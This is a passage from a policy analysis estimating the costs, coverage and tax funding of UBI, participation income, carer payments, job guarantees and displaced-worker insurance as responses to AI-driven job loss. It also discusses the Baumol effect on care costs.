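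In an evaluation of public work projects by KZN COGTA, the local government department of KwaZulu-Natal province, researchers surveyed 422 current and former participants in beadwork, food and waste projects and reported benefits for them and their households. The evaluation has a related weakness, because the organizations that ran the projects helped find people to survey and may have found it easier to trace those who had done well.

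The longest follow-up of any such program comes from the United States. Sperling relied on research about the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed about three million poor young men between 1933 and 1942, mostly to plant forests, build parks and protect land from erosion. They lived in rural camps and earned $30 a month, of which $25 went to their families. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) traced about 25,000 members from Colorado and New Mexico through census, Social Security and death records.

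Each year in the Corps raised a man's lifetime earnings by 5.2% and lengthened his life by about a year. Sperling's figure of 4.6% comes from an earlier version of the research and refers to an average stay of just under ten months, as NBER's *Long-Term Benefits of Experience in a Youth Employment Program* (2020) explains. The men also claimed pensions or disability benefits slightly later in life. But they were no more likely to have a job in the first years after leaving, and the gain in life expectancy appeared only after age 55. The program would have looked like a failure in a study that followed them for two or three years. The evaluation of Jefes y Jefas covers less than a year, so it could have missed similar benefits.

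Aizer and colleagues compared men who stayed longer with men who left sooner, because they could not find a suitable group who had never joined. They found little sign that the men who stayed longer were those who coped well with camp life and would have prospered anyway. Many men left for arbitrary reasons, and accounting for differences in background barely changed the results. It is less clear which part of the program helped, because the camps provided meals, medical care and classes as well as work. Many recruits arrived undernourished, and a longer stay made them taller and healthier, so food may have mattered as much as the job. The study also covers only young men doing outdoor labor, so it provides little evidence about what a middle-aged woman would gain from a job in a nursing home.

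If AI removed a large share of ordinary jobs, a government might have to keep people in public work for decades. Some Gulf states have done this at much higher pay than South Africa's R110 a day. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Such jobs can support high wellbeing, but they make people unwilling to accept lower pay elsewhere and dependent on the state's ability to keep funding the jobs. South Africa's low pay avoids the first problem but leaves participants poor however long they stay.

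## What each scheme would cost and whom it would reach

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost the federal government about $2.8 trillion a year, or nearly 9% of GDP, even after subtracting savings on other benefits and some extra tax revenue. The same payment to the roughly 10 million people who provide the most care would cost around $120 billion, and 10 million guaranteed jobs at $25 an hour would cost about $540 billion. Some of the assumptions behind these totals are little better than guesses.

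### The calculation

Each estimate uses the same formula:

net cost = payments − benefits replaced − tax recovered + administration + tax lost through reduced work

The United States had 73.1 million children under 18 in 2024, or 21.5% of the population, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025). That leaves about 267 million adults, so a UBI would pay out $3.2 trillion a year. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projects federal revenue of $5.6 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year, or 17.5% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion.

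A broad participation test would exclude few people. In October 2026 about 171 million people had a job or were looking for one, and all of them would pass. Another 105 million people aged 16 or over were outside the labor force, many because they were retired, ill, studying or caring for someone. The estimate counts pensioners as unable to work. It assumes that 27 million adults, about one in ten, either do none of the activities on the list or can't prove that they do any.

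The number of people who provide at least 35 hours of care a week is much less certain. Thirty-five hours a week is 1,820 hours a year, so AARP's total of 36 billion hours could come from at most 19.8 million such people, and only if nobody else provided any care. The estimate assumes 10 million, about half that number, and leaves out parents whose children need only ordinary care.

The November edition of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counts 6.9 million unemployed people and 5.5 million others who want a job but are not looking or are not available. Suppose 8 million of them take full-time jobs under the job guarantee, and another 2 million people leave jobs that pay about $17 an hour to do the same.

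The table shows the other assumptions, in cents per dollar of payments or wages.

| Assumption | UBI | Participation income | Carer payment | Job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits replaced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Tax recovered | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Administration, materials and supervision | 1 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Fall in other earnings | 20 | 20 | 40 | Pay of the 2 million who switch jobs |

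If each dollar of UBI replaced 6 cents of existing benefits, it would replace $192 billion in total, a fifth of CBO's projected spending on mandatory programs other than Social Security and health care. Many middle earners pay 12% income tax on their last dollar, and people in guaranteed jobs would also pay 7.65% of their wages in payroll tax.

Households in the OpenResearch trial lost 28 cents of other income per dollar received. The figure for a UBI is lower because nearly a quarter of adults are 65 or over, and most of them have already stopped working. The figure for carers is between OpenResearch's 28 cents and the 71 cents for Finnish mothers. The government loses 27 cents of tax, including the employer's payroll tax, on each dollar of lost earnings. South Africa's Community Work Programme spends about 43 cents on other costs for every rand it pays participants, but its wages are far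 lower.

| Billions of dollars a year | UBI | Participation income | Carer payment | Job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 267 million | 240 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Payments or wages | 3,204 | 2,880 | 120 | 520 |
| Benefits replaced | −192 | −173 | −7 | −52 |
| Tax recovered | −384 | −346 | −14 | −104 |
| Administration, materials and supervision | +32 | +86 | +6 | +156 |
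| Tax lost through reduced work | +173 | +156 | +13 | +19 |
| Net cost (rounded) | 2,830 | 2,600 | 120 | 540 |
| Share of GDP | 8.8% | 8.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The participation test saves only about 8% of the cost of a UBI, and it would save less if officials had to check more claims by hand. Atkinson's rule, which gives pensioners only a top-up to the level of the payment, would save much more. Most Social Security pensions already exceed $1,000 a month, so the rule could cut gross payments under either scheme by up to $730 billion.

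A guaranteed job costs about $54,000 a year per person, five times as much as a UBI. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) summarizes earlier work which concludes that, in an economy that no longer needs much labor, a government should tie support to work only if work has benefits that people ignore when they decide whether to take a job. These could be benefits to others, such as social connection and political stability, or to themselves, such as a structured day, which they underestimate. Without such benefits, people do better if they can choose freely whether to work. The trials in Marienthal and the Rohingya camps suggest that some benefits exist, but the refugees seemed aware of them, since most were willing to work for nothing.

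### The two least certain numbers

The cost of the carer payment depends mainly on how many people qualify, and the cost of the job guarantee on how many people take a job. The high estimate for the guarantee assumes that 10 million people without work take a guaranteed job, along with 20 million who leave jobs paying around $17 an hour. Those 20 million would be about one in eight employed Americans.

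| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying carers | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Net cost of the carer payment | $59 billion (0.2% of GDP) | $117 billion (0.4%) | $235 billion (0.7%) |
| Guaranteed jobs | 5 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Net cost of the job guarantee | $260 billion (0.8% of GDP) | $540 billion (1.7%) | $1,750 billion (5.5%) |

Private employers would probably raise pay to keep their staff, which would hold down the number who switch.

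The other assumptions matter less. If people cut back their work in response to a UBI by twice as much as the central estimate assumes, the net cost would rise by $173 billion, or 6%. However, the formula counts only the tax lost when people work less. Even in the central estimate, people would earn about $640 billion less, and the economy would lose what they would have produced.

AI job loss would change the ranking. If one in ten current jobs disappeared and everyone affected took a guaranteed job, the job guarantee would cost another $850 billion a year. A UBI would already be paying everyone, so it would gain no new recipients.

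### Who would be paid

The carer payment, the cheapest scheme, would miss most people who lose their jobs. In its October release, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.2 million unemployed people who had lost a job or finished a temporary one. If long hours of care were as common among them as among all adults, fewer than 4 in 100 would qualify for the payment. The real share is probably lower, because few people can combine a full-time job with 35 hours of care a week.

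| Person | UBI | Participation income | Carer payment | Job guarantee | Insurance for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off bookkeeper with nobody to care for | $12,000 | $12,000 if she looks for work, studies or volunteers | Nothing | $52,000 for full-time work | Part of her old pay for a limited time |
| Woman who left work years ago and cares for her father 40 hours a week | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $52,000, if she has time for the job | Nothing |
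| Graduate who has never found a job | $12,000 | $12,000 if he looks for work, studies or volunteers | Nothing | $52,000 for full-time work | Nothing |
| Accountant who keeps her job | $12,000 | $12,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A care scheme could pay the bookkeeper only if it also covered community roles, such as visiting isolated pensioners, and a local organization had a place for her. A job guarantee could help the woman caring for her father only if the program counted his care as her job.

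Most of the carer payment would also be deadweight if its purpose were to increase care. Suppose nine in ten of the 10 million recipients would have provided the same care anyway, and the other million start caring for 35 hours a week because of the money. The government then spends $120 billion a year for 1.82 billion additional hours of care, or $66 an hour, nearly four times what a home care aide earns.

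But a government may have good reasons to pay people who already provide care. *The Care Package*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, points out that women in particular often have lower lifetime earnings, a smaller pension and worse health because they provide care. The average family with an older or disabled adult to look after pays over 25% of its income toward the cost. The paper makes a public-good argument for public funding because other people also benefit when well-cared-for children are more likely to become healthy adults who work and pay taxes. It proposes funding universal child care, paid leave, a child allowance and more long-term care, instead of one payment for carers. Its claim that the benefits far exceed the cost relies partly on gains that are hard to value.

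A payment can also preserve care that might otherwise stop. Replacing 35 hours of care a week with an aide at $17 an hour would cost about $31,000 a year in wages alone. If the state would have had to hire that aide, a $12,000 payment saves money if at least about four in ten recipients would have stopped providing care without it. That share seems high, but some carers do stop because they can no longer afford to continue.

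### Paying only displaced workers

Litan presents his transition insurance as affordable, and insurance of this kind can be, probably because relatively few people have lost jobs. Average weekly pay was $1,307 in October. Replacing half of it for all 3.2 million job losers would cost about $108 billion a year, before subtracting the unemployment benefits they already get. That is less than the carer payment would cost, but each person would receive about $34,000 a year instead of $12,000. If AI eliminated one in ten jobs, the same insurance would cost about $560 billion more in the first year.

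Limiting insurance to people displaced by AI would reduce the cost but require officials to decide why each job disappeared. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a similar US program set up more than 60 years ago for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. AI could be harder than trade to identify as the cause, since a firm may adopt it, lose customers and reorganize in the same year. Many of the missing white-collar jobs also reflect a lack of hiring, and the insurance would not cover graduates who were never hired, because they have not lost a job.

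A general unemployment benefit would avoid the need to determine whether AI caused a job loss. Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposes a national minimum benefit that covers more displaced workers and lasts longer when layoffs surge. Anthropic cites evidence that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage job search. It also cites US evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself because people return to work sooner, but notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

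The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) suggests letting people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits. She considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term program, since laid-off Americans who keep their employer's plan have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. The estimate for the job guarantee leaves out health insurance, which would add $10 billion for every $1,000 a year of coverage per worker.

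### Taxes when wages fall

The federal deficit reached $2 trillion in the first 11 months of the fiscal year, more than the $1.85 trillion CBO had projected in February for the whole year (Revell, 2026, *Federal budget deficit reaches $2T in first 11 months of fiscal year*). A UBI funded by borrowing would more than double the deficit.

Job loss would make this worse, because about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). The paper attributes about a fifth of individual income tax to business and investment income. The rest, plus payroll taxes, comes to about $4 trillion in 2026, or 30 cents per dollar of wages. Corporate income tax brings in only about 11 cents per dollar of domestic profits. If a fifth of wages became profits and GDP stayed the same, the government would lose roughly $500 billion a year,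 nearly as much as the job guarantee would cost. Taxes on dividends would recover some of it.

Economic growth from AI may not ease the pressure on public budgets. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models European countries that tax labor more heavily than capital and fund health care and education from taxes. In its main scenario, AI raises output by 12%, but the budget deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added (roughly GDP), because tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy while public services expand to meet demand. If governments instead hold services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points. The model has no unemployment and assumes that cash benefits grow in line with the economy, so new payments to people without jobs would add to the pressure.

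Korinek and Lockwood show that raising tax rates on wages eventually stops working. The most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

maximum labor tax revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. Suppose ε is 0.5, so a 10% rise in take-home pay increases hours by about 5%. If workers receive 60% of income, the maximum is 46% of output. If their share drops to 10%, the maximum is 9.5%, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 95%. That would barely pay for the UBI, with almost nothing left for schools, pensions or defense.

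### Taxing consumption, capital and AI

Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation toward consumption as labor's share of income falls. A shareholder who earns no wage still pays a consumption tax when she spends her wealth. In their model, a constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. The consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

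Household consumption is about two-thirds of GDP and taxable personal income about 80%, according to Korinek and Lockwood. The table shows the extra tax rate needed to fund each scheme, based on these shares and assuming people do not change their behavior in response. It also shows how much the economy would have to grow to fund the scheme without higher rates. One estimate assumes the extra output is taxed at today's average of 17.5%, and the other assumes it all becomes profits taxed at 11%.

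| Scheme | Extra consumption tax | Extra income tax | Extra output, taxed at today's average | Extra output, all of it profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | 13.3% | 11.1% | 51% | 78% |
| Participation income | 12.2% | 10.2% | 46% | 72% |
| Carer payment | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Job guarantee | 2.5% | 2.1% | 10% | 15% |

At the 1.8% annual growth that CBO expects after 2026, output would take about 23 years to rise by 51%. Even then, the growth would pay for a UBI only if the government spent none of the new revenue on anything else and never raised the payment in real terms. Faster growth from AI could shorten that time considerably.

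Growiec and colleagues caution that consumption taxes generally take a larger share of income from poorer people. A UBI would more than make up for this. Someone who spends $30,000 a year would pay about $4,000 more in consumption tax but receive about $10,600 from the UBI after income tax. Under a carer payment, a poor person who doesn't qualify would pay the extra tax and get nothing back, though the tax would be small.

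Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would have to be 37.5% to replace all current US taxes, including state and local ones. Adding a UBI would raise the rate to about 51%, which would give people a strong reason to buy goods off the books. A consumption tax also doesn't apply to unpaid work. With an extra 13.3% tax, an hour of care that costs $17 would cost $19.26, but a daughter's own time would remain untaxed. Unless the government exempted paid care, the tax that funded a UBI would encourage families to provide more care themselves.

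PERI prefers to tax income from capital. Korinek and Lockwood object that this discourages investment, except when the tax falls on unusually high profits that a firm would earn anyway, for example because it has little competition. They would tax ordinary returns only if taxing consumption could not raise enough money. The disagreement is partly about timing, because an owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax for years, while laid-off workers need money now.

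Several proposals would tax AI directly. *Position* (2026) argues for research on taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when households use them, because taxing businesses' use would make it more expensive to use AI to produce other things. They would also avoid early taxes on robots and computing power. That advice suits AI companies, and Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, though Anthropic had no say in the analysis. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an alternative in which AI companies pay tax in shares, giving the public part-ownership. It also cites skeptics who think governments may be unable to define a robot well enough to tax it.

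A 20% tax on households' use of AI would fund the job guarantee only if households spent $2.7 trillion a year on AI, or about 8% of GDP. If AI systems eventually ran their own companies and reinvested nearly everything they earned, even a general consumption tax might not raise enough. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital itself. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%.

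### Why care becomes more expensive

Care tends to get more expensive relative to other things as the rest of the economy gets more productive. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. If AI lets an accountant serve twice as many clients, her firm can raise her pay and still charge less per client. An aide who sits with a frail man for an hour still provides one hour of care, but her agency has to raise her pay too or lose her to better-paid work. The price of that hour therefore goes up.

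In Bastani and colleagues' model, the cost of services relative to other goods depends on wages and on how much of the work machines do in each sector. Suppose machines do 40% of the tasks in private business and 20% in public services. A 10% rise in wages then makes services about 1.9% more expensive relative to other goods (1.1^0.2), even if neither sector automates further. Faster automation in private business raises wages and widens the gap between the two sectors. When health care or education becomes relatively more expensive, people generally cut back by less than the price rises, so these services take up a growing share of spending.

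In the main scenario, higher relative costs add less than 0.1 percentage points to the deficit, and the shift of income from labor to capital accounts for almost all the rest of the increase. Over several decades, though, higher relative costs could substantially reduce how much care a fixed payment buys. At $17 an hour, $1,000 pays for 59 hours of an aide's time. If wages rise by half and the payment stays the same, it pays for 39.

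Mass job loss could instead make care cheaper by lowering aides' pay. The Baumol effect depends on rising wages, but wages fall in Bastani and colleagues' model if the amount of capital is fixed, and millions of displaced workers could be competing for jobs as aides. A job guarantee at $25 an hour would largely prevent that drop in pay, since few aides would work for less.
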